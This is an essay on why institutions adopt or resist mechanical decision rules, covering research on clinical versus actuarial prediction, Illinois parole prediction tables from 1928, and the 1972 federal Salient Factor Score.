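# Why institutions adopt or resist mechanical decision rules for high-stakes risk

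## What a mechanical decision rule is, and why accuracy alone does not explain its use

A mechanical decision rule is a procedure that combines the same inputs in the same way for every case to produce an estimate or a decision. A parole board uses one if it adds up points for age, offence and prior convictions and looks up the chance of parole failure in a table. So does a tax office that grants a credit to every household below a certain income. The alternative is expert judgment, in which a person weighs the case as a whole, often without being able to explain the steps that led to the conclusion. Researchers call this "clinical" judgment because clinical psychologists did much of the early arguing about it, but the term also covers judgments by loan officers, judges and admissions committees.

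Institutions that handle serious risks have had mechanical decision rules available for about a century. Some adopted them quickly, some refused them for decades, and some formally adopted them but went on deciding as before. Whether the rules predict better than people explains surprisingly little of this pattern, although the evidence on that question is unusually good.

### Inputs, formulas and force

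The inputs to a mechanical decision rule need not be numbers, or even hard facts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) stress the difference between the kind of data and the way of combining them. For example, a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" as one of its inputs, and a committee can discuss test scores without using a formula.

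A mechanical rule also doesn't have to rest on statistics. An actuarial rule takes its estimates from records of how past cases turned out, as a life insurer's tables do. The income limit for a tax credit isn't based on such records, but a clerk applies it just as mechanically, and it can be perfectly repeatable without predicting anything.

Rules also differ in how much discretion they leave the decision-maker. An advisory rule gives an estimate that the decision-maker may ignore. A presumptive rule sets a default, and anyone who departs from it must give reasons. A binding rule must be followed. A decision that goes against a rule's recommendation is called an override, and the frequency of overrides is often a better guide to how much the rule constrains decisions than its official label.

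Institutions mix these degrees. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reports that he knew of four American universities that applied a formula to applicants. All four used it only to screen out people below a cut score, and staff then chose among the rest by judgment.

### Base rates and the two kinds of error

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people will fail, which could mean reoffending, defaulting, or dying on the ward, depending on the setting. That 10 percent is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in the whole group. A rule flags 200 of the 1,000 as risky, and 60 of those 200 go on to fail. The rule has raised 140 false alarms and missed the other 40 failures.

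The rule helps predict who will fail, since 30 percent of the people it flags do, compared with 5 percent of those it doesn't flag. Yet it is wrong about 180 people, while a rule that flags nobody is wrong about only 100.

The number of correct predictions therefore cannot settle whether to use the rule. Compared with flagging nobody, the rule avoids 60 misses but adds 140 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A parole board that dreads a murder by someone it released will put the ratio far higher, and a prisoner held for no reason will put it lower. Statistics can show how moving the cut-off reduces one error and increases the other, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Experts make the same choice, without having to write it down, whenever they decide a case.

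### How well the formulas do

Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He had found about 20 studies in which a formula and human experts predicted the same outcomes, the earliest being the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 work on parole in Illinois. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula matched or beat the experts in every one. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

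The experts often had more information than the mechanical rule. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming freshmen. They interviewed each student and had an eight-page personal form, a personality inventory and a batch of aptitude and interest tests. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. It did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

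*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test of Meehl's claim, pooled studies of human health and behaviour going back to the 1920s and found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out roughly even and 8 favoured the expert. A study counted as favouring one method only if the margin was about as large as the gap between a 60 percent hit rate and a 50 percent one. The team excluded any study in which the formula had information that the expert lacked, and in most of the remaining studies the expert had extra information. The eight studies that favoured the expert had no obvious feature in common, and neither years of experience nor professional training made much difference.

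This is a moderate result, since in nearly half the studies the formula brought no meaningful gain in accuracy. The argument for using it in those cases is that it costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Dawes showed that a formula needs little sophistication. Regression, the standard way to build one, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan used a much cruder method. They put the inputs on a common scale, arranged each so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, and then either drew the weights at random, ten thousand times, or made them all equal. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows the results of validation, which means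 testing the regression weights on cases that weren't used to fit them.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

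Random weights matched or beat the average judge in every row. Equal weights beat regression in three of the four, because regression needs many cases per input before its fine-tuning pays off. (The .19 in the bottom row rests on only 23 students, so the exact gap there deserves little trust.)

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

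A recent paper argues that the contest was never quite fair. Recht (2025), in *The Actuarys's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, starts from the scoring. Sort people into groups that share the same recorded facts, and let q be the share of a group that fails. A forecaster who has only those facts must give everyone in the group the same estimate, p. Score each estimate by its squared distance from what happened, counting failure as 1 and success as 0. The group's average penalty is then

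q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p equals q. The best possible forecast is the group's own failure rate, which is what an experience table records from past cases. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, Recht says, statistical rules win almost by definition.

That overstates it a little. The algebra shows that nobody working from the same facts can beat the true group rates. It does not show that an expert who knows more must lose, or that random weights should beat a trained judge. Researchers had to discover both empirically. But Recht is right that the studies are narrow. They compare predictions of a few simple outcomes, made from facts someone has already coded, and score them on average. They don't address whether the outcome was the right one to predict, or what a person is owed as an individual. Rules also become less accurate as populations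 change. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. A formula gives a certain professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor has just broken a femur and is in a hip cast. No sensible person would stick with 84 percent. The formula leaves out the injury because such injuries are rare, but there are so many different rare facts that the cases in which one of them matters could add up to a sizeable group.

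Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. If an expert sees the formula's prediction, follows it in 900 cases and overrides it in 100, any difference between their records comes from those 100 cases. An expert whose overrides were right more often than wrong would outperform the formula. Experts in the comparative studies did not, so on balance their overrides must have done harm. They treated too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg. A hip cast is unmistakable and its consequence is undisputed, but a parole board can be wrong about whether a prisoner has changed, and people can disagree about what that change implies.

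Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this reply. Most disagreements between expert and formula may arise because the expert weighs ordinary facts badly, or differently from day to day, rather than because of special facts. Some overrides could still be good, but in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated them from the rest. They advised allowing overrides only with strong justification, which favors presumptive rules over binding ones.

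### The puzzle, and four explanations

Accuracy alone does not explain who adopts mechanical rules. Grove and Meehl found that after 66 years of consistent results, most professionals still predicted by judgment. If accuracy had decided the matter, the fields with the clearest studies would have adopted rules first, and the holdouts would be fields where experts had been shown to predict better. Grove and Meehl put the resistance down mainly to poor scientific education, but also to fear for jobs, wounded self-image and a general dislike of being beaten by a machine. Psychologists have since run experiments on distrust of algorithms.

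Ignorance may well explain much of the resistance among clinicians, but it does not explain why the same people change their minds. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a point system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. The answer was that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising that it could not defend cuts made by intuition. Dawes mentions no new evidence on accuracy during those six months. By contrast, a Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although no judge known to Dawes had ever done better at the task.

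What changed in Oregon was the committee's exposure to other people, and the explanations worth testing mostly concern exposure of one kind or another.

Professional status is the exception, because it concerns who within the institution loses discretion. Grove and Meehl imagine the senior partners of a law firm learning that paralegals can predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they can. The partners are miserable even though their jobs are safe. If status explains resistance, then resistance should rise with the standing of the people who would lose discretion, however accurate the rule is. We would also expect high-ranking professions to keep rules advisory, and binding rules to apply to clerks and junior staff.

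Liability concerns who pays when a decision goes wrong. A rule can protect the person who followed it, or it can produce a written number that a plaintiff can use in court. Liability should therefore lead institutions to adopt rules where following one counts as a defence and avoid them where the number can be used against them. Changes in the law should affect practice more than new research does, and overrides should tend towards whichever error brings less blame.

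Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can see how a decision was made and check it. On this account, rules spread when people outside an institution gain the power to demand reasons. We would then expect institutions to prefer short, simple, published rules, even over more accurate ones that nobody can understand, and to have little interest in rules where no outsiders are asking for reasons.

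Scandal mostly affects when institutions adopt mechanical rules. A notorious failure of judgment makes the old way indefensible for a while, so adoption should come in bursts after public disasters, with the research unused until then. A notorious failure of the rule itself should likewise lead institutions to abandon or loosen it.

The four overlap, and in many cases they will all predict the same outcome. Their predictions differ when, for example, a scandal strikes a profession secure enough to withstand it.

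### Porter on numbers and distrust

The historian Theodore Porter gives the fullest version of the legibility argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials and professions adopt rigid quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. In a later essay, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, which would make having to calculate by rule a sign of weakness.

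The main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams, canals and flood defences. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, others usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone early in the twentieth century, and it had little need of a standard method. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it, but by Porter's account the law changed little at first. The pressure came from electricity companies, which opposed public power, and railways, which opposed subsidised canals. Both sent people to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had estimated freight volumes or chosen its interest rate. They won few of these fights, but they made it harder for the Corps to defend its figures by appealing to its authority as engineers.

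Rival agencies did more damage. On the Kings River in California, the Corps wanted a dam for flood control and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted one for irrigation. A presidential directive said that the balance of benefits should decide which agency built it, but each agency counted benefits in a way that favoured itself. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Uniform rules looked like the only way to avoid another one. The Bureau of the Budget supervised the writing of these rules, and the agencies brought in economists to make the methods respectable. In this account, nobody adopts a rule because a study has shown that its forecasts are accurate.

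More secure professions behaved differently. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Ravetz's review of the book, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian England asked the public to rely on their skill and judgment. They fended off government attempts to standardise the accounts of insurance firms, even though the industry had already produced serious scandals. American accountants made much the same plea in the 1920s and 1930s and largely failed, because regulators and courts would not trust their judgment. Fear of lawsuits also kept them from giving opinions on a firm's soundness, so liability as well as distrust limited their use of judgment. The English case is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats scandal as the main cause of standard rules.

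Much official quantification requires a great deal of judgment about what to count, which model to use and how to handle what nobody knows, and it can force officials to think harder than they did before. This is a serious objection to Porter's thesis, which treats numbers as a replacement for judgment and suggests that the replacement is shallower. People may also use numbers because they work, in which case some of the prestige of numbers is deserved.

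The Kings River case gives the objection some support, since two agencies applied the same cost-benefit standard and reached opposite answers. Porter partly concedes the point, remarking that accountants hide many acts of judgment behind their routines and that following a rule is always a matter of degree. The thesis is therefore better supported on why outsiders demand a number than on how much the number constrains the officials who produce it.

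## Parole prediction in Illinois, 1928 to the 1960s

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the sentence ends, under supervision and on conditions. American parole boards gained most of their power in the early twentieth century, when states turned to indeterminate sentences. A judge set a wide range of years, and the board decided when within that range to release the prisoner. By 1925 all but two of the 48 states had parole laws. Reformers wanted punishment to fit the person rather than the crime, so someone had to assess thousands of people. Illinois was the first state to give its board a statistical table for this purpose, and for decades almost no other state copied it.

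### The board before the table

In the mid-1920s the Illinois parole board had little time to assess each prisoner. According to the legal scholar Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, a supervisor and three assistants handled parole for more than 7,000 prisoners. They spent two or three minutes with each man and read mainly the prosecutor's statement and a synopsis of the case. The papers in each file were unsorted, and researchers later needed a day, and sometimes three, to sort and read a single file. Many files showed that the prisoner had hired a lawyer to win parole, or that a prominent politician was working on the case. The researchers concluded that the few men who got parole had been "guessed out of" prison.

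In 1927 the legislature enlarged the parole board to a supervisor and nine members and gave it money for investigators. Panels of three now sat at each of the main prisons, Joliet, Menard and Pontiac, and the chairman said they usually talked to a man three or four times before releasing him. The panels' reasoning was still thin. One panel refused parole to a young burglar, noting that he had once been tried for killing his stepfather and acquitted, that the authorities thought him "a pretty bad young man", and that he needed a substantial lesson. It had already paroled his accomplice, who had no record.

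The chairman had also asked three academics to study the whole system. They were Ernest Burgess, the Chicago sociologist whose work became the earliest study in Meehl's review, and two legal scholars, Andrew Bruce and Albert Harno. Much of their 1928 report recommended improving judgment through fuller files, trained investigators and board members who had studied the theory of parole. Burgess also wanted the board to use a table to predict how prisoners would do on parole.

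### Burgess's points

Burgess started with the records of 3,000 men, the last 1,000 paroled from each of the three prisons up to the end of 1924, so that every man had been out for at least two and a half years. He recorded whether each man had violated parole, along with about two dozen facts about him, including his offence, accomplices, father's nationality, work record, earlier convictions, neighbourhood and punishments in prison.

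The method needs only counting and adding:

1. Take one factor, such as marital status, and divide the men into its categories.
2. Work out the percentage of men in each category who violated parole.
3. Give a man one point if his category's rate is below the average for all the men.
4. Repeat this for all 21 factors in the score and add up his points.
5. Group the men by total points and work out the violation rate of each group. The result is an experience table.

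At Joliet, the average parole violation rate was 28.4 percent, and a man gained a point for each of 21 factors on which his category had a lower rate than that. Men whom the researchers classed as a "farm boy", a category of the factor called social type, had a rate of 16.7 percent, so a farm boy gained a point. Men whom a psychiatric examination had found "egocentric" had a rate of 38.0 percent, so an egocentric man got no point for personality. An egocentric farm boy who finished with 13 points belonged to a group of 91 men, of whom 8.8 percent had violated parole. If the psychiatrist had instead called him "socially inadequate", a category with a rate of 22.6 percent, he would have had 14 points and belonged to a group with a rate of 2.2 percent.

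Burgess's rule gave a man one point for belonging to a category with a below-average rate of parole violation, however small the difference. Gangsters at Joliet had a violation rate of 24.1 percent, a little below the average, so a gangster got the same credit as a recent immigrant, whose group had a rate of 4.0 percent. The rates for some categories also varied widely between prisons. The rate for drug addicts was 83.3 percent at Joliet and 4.3 percent at Pontiac, which suggests that some of these groups were tiny. Clark Tibbitts, who had been a research assistant on the study, later ignored any category within five percentage points of the average, a change that would have removed the gangster's point.

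The sociologist Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the finished table:

| Points | Men in group | Percent who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0 |

Harcourt writes that Burgess applied the score to all 3,000 men, but the groups in this table add up to only 1,000. The percentages imply 285 violators, or 28.5 percent, which is almost exactly the Joliet rate and higher than the rates at Menard (26.5 percent) and Pontiac (22.1 percent). *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess 1936) confirms that the table covers only Joliet. It describes the Joliet table as based on 1,000 cases in nine groups, with violation rates from 1.5 to 76 percent.

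The table sorted these men well. Of the 603 with ten points or more, 83 violated parole, or 14 percent. Among the other 397, 51 percent did. However, Burgess tested the points on the same men he had used to draw them up, so the table had not yet been validated. Its records also came only from men whom earlier boards had chosen to release, and nobody knew how those still in prison would have behaved on parole.

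### Nationality, social type and eugenics

Although the adding was mechanical, many of the inputs came from somebody's opinion. The psychiatrist's prognosis was one factor, and the trial judge's and prosecutor's views on leniency were another. Social type, with its hobos, drunkards and "ne'er-do-wells", depended on how a researcher read the file. (A ne'er-do-well, in the report's usage, was a man who did not live entirely by crime but never stayed within the law for long.)

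A prisoner could also gain or lose a point because of his father's nationality. Burgess found the lowest violation rates among recent immigrant groups such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, and the highest among older groups such as the Irish, British and Germans. He counted Black prisoners, the second-largest group, but Harcourt found no violation rates by race in the report.

Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, argue that parole prediction tables grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that most crime comes from an inferior class of people who are defective from birth. On this view, the indeterminate sentence let "normal" offenders who had slipped go home soon, while keeping the incorrigible locked up for as long as the law allowed, which also kept them from having children. A statistical score was meant to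 show where each prisoner fell between the two. Much of early mathematical statistics had also developed in pursuit of eugenic aims.

Stevenson and Cox find the clearest case of eugenic thinking at Harvard, where Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck built prediction tables at about the same time as Burgess. The Gluecks believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies, and they wanted special tribunals that could confine such people for life. Burgess belonged to the Chicago school of sociology, which stressed neighbourhood and upbringing. But Stevenson and Cox argue that the Chicago sociologists never rejected eugenic thinking and worked alongside it, and that Burgess's score plainly uses its concepts and language.

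Stevenson and Cox rely on indirect evidence because early writers on prediction mostly did not announce a eugenic purpose. The evidence consists of the words those writers used, what they wanted the score to do, and their other beliefs. Stevenson and Cox do not think that bad origins automatically make today's risk scores unacceptable, or that a score is necessarily worse than a judge's intuition.

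The argument is more convincing about the intellectual climate than about this table. Burgess wrote that a man with an even chance of violating parole need not be held until his maximum term. He could instead be placed with unusual care and supervised closely, while parole officers spent less time on men who would succeed anyway. Someone who wanted to confine the unfit permanently would hardly have recommended that. Burgess's figures on immigrants also conflicted with the ranking of nationalities that American eugenicists of the 1920s favoured. Still, "ne'er-do-well" sounds like a judgment of a man's nature, and a parole board could read a low score the same way.

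Eugenics does not explain why some states adopted prediction tables and others did not. The Gluecks held eugenic views more openly than Burgess and worked with prisoners from the Massachusetts Reformatory, but Illinois was the state that put a table to use.

### An advisory table

The 1928 report recommended that the parole board put its work on "a scientific basis" and stated that one competent statistician could do the job. The board began using Burgess's system in 1932 and 1933. By then John Landesco, a field worker on the original study, had joined the board. At his urging, the legislature passed a law in 1933 to hire sociologists and actuaries to make predictions for every man considered for parole. Ferris Laune became "Sociologist and Actuary" at Joliet, and by 1939 the board had three such officials.

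People inside the institution did much to bring the rule in. This is consistent with the idea that professionals resist rules to protect their status, because the members of the board gave up very little. The actuary's figure was advisory. He reported the violation rate for each prisoner's group, and the members also had a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history, a parole officer's report on the man's job and home, and a hearing with the prisoner. Burgess told the American Prison Association in 1936 that board members "must use their own best judgment" and that the figure would not serve its purpose if they used it too mechanically. The 1928 committee had even proposed giving board members the independence and pay of the state's supreme court judges, so the reform as a whole offered them more status.

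Parole officials faced a hostile public. Burgess's 1936 address lists recent Chicago editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole" and "Abolish the Parole Board?". One of them counted five crimes by paroled men in three days. The papers never wrote about men who did well on parole, and Burgess saw statistics as the only answer. He wanted the board to publish results every year, checked by an outside expert or committee, and said that only something of this kind would win and keep public confidence. This closely fits Porter's account of weak officials who turn to numbers because outsiders distrust them. But Burgess also told his audience that, in addition to all the data, a board must consider the public when feeling in a community ran high against a prisoner. Public hostility could therefore keep a man in prison even if his prediction score was excellent.

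After three years, Burgess reported that violations at one prison were 40 percent below the number the table predicted. This was partly because the board had released more men from the low-risk groups, but after he allowed for that, violations were still 18.8 percent below the prediction. The shift toward low-risk men suggests that board members were taking some notice of the scores, though they might have picked many of the same men without them. The remaining drop is harder to credit to the table, since the scores cannot explain why men with the same score were behaving better than before. Burgess pointed to closer supervision and to a general improvement in policing and the courts. The remaining drop also meant that the table was already overestimating the risk.

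### Laune's hunches and Ohlin's revision

Nearly all of Burgess's factors described a man's life before prison. Laune objected that a score built on them could hardly reflect any change in him since then, although reform was supposed to be the purpose of prison. To find factors that could change, he asked a few inmates in 1934 for their hunches about how 150 men they knew would do on parole. He then turned the reasons behind those hunches into a questionnaire on attitudes that any prisoner could fill in.

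The hunches could not be tested until the men had been released. By 1950 the sociologist Lloyd Ohlin, working with Richard Lawrence, could trace 110 of the 150. Schuessler reports that the hunches did slightly worse overall than Burgess's score, and that neither did much better than assuming everyone would behave like the average parolee. Wenk (1979), in *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index*, a later study of prediction methods in California, adds that two of the four inmates predicted a little better than the score and one considerably worse. Ohlin and Lawrence also tried the questionnaire on 823 men, building scoring instruments on half of the sample and testing them on the rest. Burgess's kind of factor separated successes from failures better in the first half, but held up less well than the attitude questions in the second. Laune's idea therefore had some merit, though it never produced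 a clearly better table.

Keeping the table up to date was the larger problem. Schuessler describes a federal study in which violation rates rose steadily from group to group among 5,683 prisoners, but followed no clear pattern among 2,838 men released in the next six months. Illinois had built a new table in 1938 from 9,000 cases. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that violations had fallen in every group, so the table predicted too many. Ohlin found the same among 8,013 men released between 1936 and 1944. His remedy was to update the table every year. Parole could last five years, but first-year violations bore a steady relation to the final total, so the actuary could estimate that total without waiting.

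Ohlin's main study, from 1951, used records of more than 17,000 men whom Illinois had paroled between 1925 and 1945. He tried various ways of weighting the factors and found that simple points worked as well as any, much as Dawes later found with equal weights. He also found that 12 factors predicted as well as Burgess's 21. The prison at Joliet switched to a 12-factor table, which omitted nationality and race on statistical grounds but kept social type and the psychiatrist's prognosis.

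### Why other states held back

As late as 1955, Schuessler described Illinois as the only state that routinely compiled prediction data and used them in choosing whom to parole. Harcourt reports that by 1961 one other state was using statistical prediction. Evjen surveyed the states for a 1962 article, and according to Wenk, 44 of the 48 that replied had never used prediction tables to select people for parole.

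Harcourt attributes the early delay to lack of money. He argues that officials wanted statistical prediction from the start but relied on personal judgment because they could not yet afford anything else. The evidence from Illinois partly supports him. Its overworked officials in the mid-1920s could not have kept the records a table needs, and the state adopted a table within a few years of getting a larger budget. Similarly, California had no real field staff to follow up its parolees until the 1930s. But Illinois first spent its new money on more personal judgment, through extra board members, longer interviews and investigators. The table came later and cost little by comparison. Illinois also created its actuaries' posts in 1933, during the worst of the Depression. Lack of money is a fair explanation for the delay in the 1920s, and perhaps for poorer states in the 1930s, but it is a weak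 explanation for why 44 states still did not use prediction tables in 1962.

The first reason Wenk gives for corrections workers' reluctance to use the tables is that the tables did not predict very well, and money is not among the other reasons. In 1949, Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan had compared 22 published tables with the simplest forecast, which assumes that everyone will do what the majority does. On average, the tables made only 16 percent fewer errors. Burgess's Joliet table does about as well. Predicting success for all 1,000 men gives 285 errors, while predicting failure for the 110 men in the bottom two groups and success for the rest gives 243, which is 15 percent fewer.

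That is a small gain for a new office of actuaries, but a count of errors treats a man with a 2 percent risk and one with a 44 percent risk alike, as predicted successes, and any board would want to know the difference. The comparison with a crude forecast also leaves out the boards' unaided judgment, which was the real alternative.

The second reason on Wenk's list is that many officials believed an experienced person could do better than a table. The studies described earlier give that belief little support, but it had some basis. When a researcher named Rogers asked more than 400 people in corrections about 20 factors, they got more of them right than wrong. Burgess had told an audience in 1936 that the statistics almost always confirmed common sense. A board member who already knew that drifters with long records were bad risks may have wondered what an actuary could add. Dawes later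 argued that the advantage lay in combining the facts, but a board member could not have seen that advantage in any single case.

The last reason was that tables seemed to conflict with treating each prisoner as an individual. Wenk quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1940 imagined a parole candidate named John Brown. If 72 percent of men with his history succeed, Allport wrote, that "tells us nothing about John." The figure cannot show whether John will succeed, as Burgess acknowledged, but a board that releases a thousand such men can expect about 280 failures, and it has to decide about John on some basis. Harcourt's history makes this objection look rather odd. The reformers who campaigned for individual treatment in 1909 wanted researchers to collect data on the causes of crime and compare the effects of treatments, so that officials could predict which would work on which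 offender. By the 1950s officials were citing the same ideal as a reason not to use the statistics.

Parole boards defended experience and the individual case much as an established profession might, though they had little status to protect. The historian David Rothman, whom Harcourt quotes, describes them as amateurs who decided hastily and almost without thinking. Porter's argument implies that officials this weak should have been among the first to adopt a formula to shield themselves from criticism. They probably didn't because the formula offered little protection. Newspapers attacked boards over individual crimes, and a board that had just released a murderer could hardly reply that only 2 percent of men with his score fail. Refusing parole to anyone notorious was safer and required no prediction table, and none of the editorials that Burgess mentions complained about a man who had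 stayed in prison too long.

Statistical prediction gained wider acceptance only in the 1970s. The designers of that decade's federal parole score adopted Burgess's plain addition because staff could easily calculate the score in the field. Illinois abolished release on parole a few years later.

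## The federal parole score of 1972 and the sentencing guidelines that followed

In Burgess's day, newspapers attacked parole boards for releasing dangerous men, and a prediction table was no defence against that charge. By 1970, lawyers were instead criticising the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners went free, for exercising enormous discretion and refusing to explain its decisions. The board could answer that criticism by publishing a formula, and by the end of 1973 it was using one in all its release decisions. A decade later, Congress applied the idea to sentencing and made it binding on judges, many of whom fought it.

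### A board that gave no reasons

*Federal Parole Procedures* (Johnson, 1973) describes how the federal parole board worked in 1971. Johnson, a law professor at Berkeley, studied the board for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The board's eight members and eight examiners held nearly 12,000 hearings a year, most lasting ten or fifteen minutes. Prisoners had no lawyer and could not see their files. Examiners ran two-thirds of the hearings but had no vote. Two members voted on each case, and by the board's own rough estimate they disagreed about 30 percent of the time, in which case a third member cast the deciding vote.

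Under the law, the parole board was to release prisoners who would probably stay out of trouble, if their release was compatible with "the welfare of society". Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, complained in 1969 that the board had never published rules for applying this standard, or even a list of the factors it considered. In 1971 the board published a list, which included "religion", but gave no weights. A booklet told prisoners that the board was mainly interested in their future. Johnson thought this misleading, because the board often held murderers and tax evaders past their first eligible date even when it was sure they would not offend again.

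The board also gave no reasons for its decisions. Its members agreed that prisoners deserved reasons, but worried that providing them would cause delay and that the courts would find fault with them. By then the board was under pressure from several sides. The Administrative Conference adopted its recommendations in June 1972, and the board agreed to almost all of them. *Parole Legislation* (1972), from the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, records three days of subcommittee hearings in July on five bills to change parole law. The board began piloting the new guidelines in October.

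This timing suggests that the board adopted the score more for legibility than for accuracy, since the evidence for statistical prediction had been much the same for decades. Legibility is harder to separate from liability as an explanation, because prisoners were suing the board to make it explain its decisions.

Johnson also warned that a board would not necessarily become more lenient by stating its policy openly. He thought it was easier to show mercy in one case than to defend a general policy of mercy.

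### Selling the board a table

The research came from the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a private body working on a federal grant. Its report *The Operational Use of an Experience Table* acknowledges that the prediction tables produced over previous decades had seldom been used in practice. The researchers therefore decided to follow the example of market research and ask what the intended users would accept.

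The researchers first offered the board a seven-factor table from California, which predicted about as well for federal prisoners as for Californian ones. The members distrusted it because seven factors seemed too few, and because all seven described the prisoner on arrival and left out his conduct in prison and his release plans. Parole board members had made the second objection at a workshop in June 1971, which Peter Hoffman and H. M. Goldstein wrote up for the project. The first objection was weak, because regression drops factors that overlap with others and a short list can carry as much information as a long one. The researchers gave way on both points anyway and built a twenty-factor table by Burgess's method, using only 315 cases. The board approved it for a trial.

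The trial ran on live cases from November 1971 to June 1972, and the researchers assigned cases to groups by the digits of prison numbers. In 575 cases, the members saw the table and wrote down their own estimate of the prisoner's chance of success. In 477, they wrote an estimate without seeing the table. Another 173 cases included the table but no form for an estimate, and 956 went through in the usual way.

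Members who saw the table gave estimates closer to it, with an average gap of 12.5 percentage points instead of 17.3. But whether or not they had seen the table, members put the average prisoner's chance of success near 61 percent, compared with about 70 percent in the table. Those who saw it were also more willing to lower an estimate to match the table than to raise one.

Risk also came to count for more in the decisions. In ordinary cases, the correlation between a prisoner's score and the time the board held him was −.18, meaning that higher-risk prisoners were held only slightly longer. With the table and the form, it was −.30. But it was −.29 when members only had to write down their own guess, so asking them to think about risk had about the same effect as giving them an estimate of it.

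Pairs of members came closer to agreeing on risk, yet they split their votes as often as before. This would make sense if they disagreed about how much punishment a crime deserved. Two people can agree that a bank robber has a 70 percent chance of not reoffending and still differ by years on how long a sentence he deserves, and a prediction table can't settle that disagreement.

### The Salient Factor Score

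The board's pilot used a score of eleven yes-or-no items. A nine-item version, the Salient Factor Score, replaced it in November 1973. In *Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Hoffman, by then the board's director of research, and Beck explain how they chose the items. They started from 66 facts in the files of 902 people who left federal prison in the first half of 1970. They counted a release as a success if the person went two years without a new sentence of 60 days or more, a return to prison for breaking parole rules, or a warrant for absconding.

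| Item | Points | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions: none / one or two / three or more | 2 / 1 / 0 | 88.5 / 72.5 / 60.1 |
| Prior incarcerations: none / one or two / three or more | 2 / 1 / 0 | 80.9 / 66.4 / 56.6 |
| First locked up at 18 or older / younger | 1 / 0 | 71.0 / 56.6 |
| Present offence did not / did involve car theft | 1 / 0 | 72.9 / 52.6 |
| Never / ever had parole revoked | 1 / 0 | 73.4 / 52.3 |
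| No history / history of opiate or barbiturate use | 1 / 0 | 70.2 / 54.4 |
| Finished / did not finish high school | 1 / 0 | 72.8 / 64.2 |
| Worked or studied for six of the last 24 months in the community / did not | 1 / 0 | 72.2 / 60.9 |
| Plans / does not plan to live with spouse or children | 1 / 0 | 82.5 / 62.9 |

The total runs from 0 to 11, and a high score means a low risk. Hoffman and Beck excluded arrests that had not led to a conviction, although these predicted failure, because they thought it wrong to hold them against a prisoner. The clerk scoring a case did not have to judge whether a man was a ne'er-do-well or egocentric, as Burgess's researchers had, but could still be misled by an inaccurate file.

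Hoffman and Beck then validated the score on 1,581 other people released in 1970:

| Score | Board's label | People | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | Very good | 227 | 91.2 |
| 6–8 | Good | 459 | 79.1 |
| 4–5 | Fair | 471 | 68.4 |
| 0–3 | Poor | 424 | 55.4 |

The score held up better over time than the Illinois tables had. *Classification for Parole Decision Policy* (Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues, 1978) reports that the score's correlation with success was .32 in a sample of 1,011 people released in 1972, compared with .28 in the 1970 validation sample.

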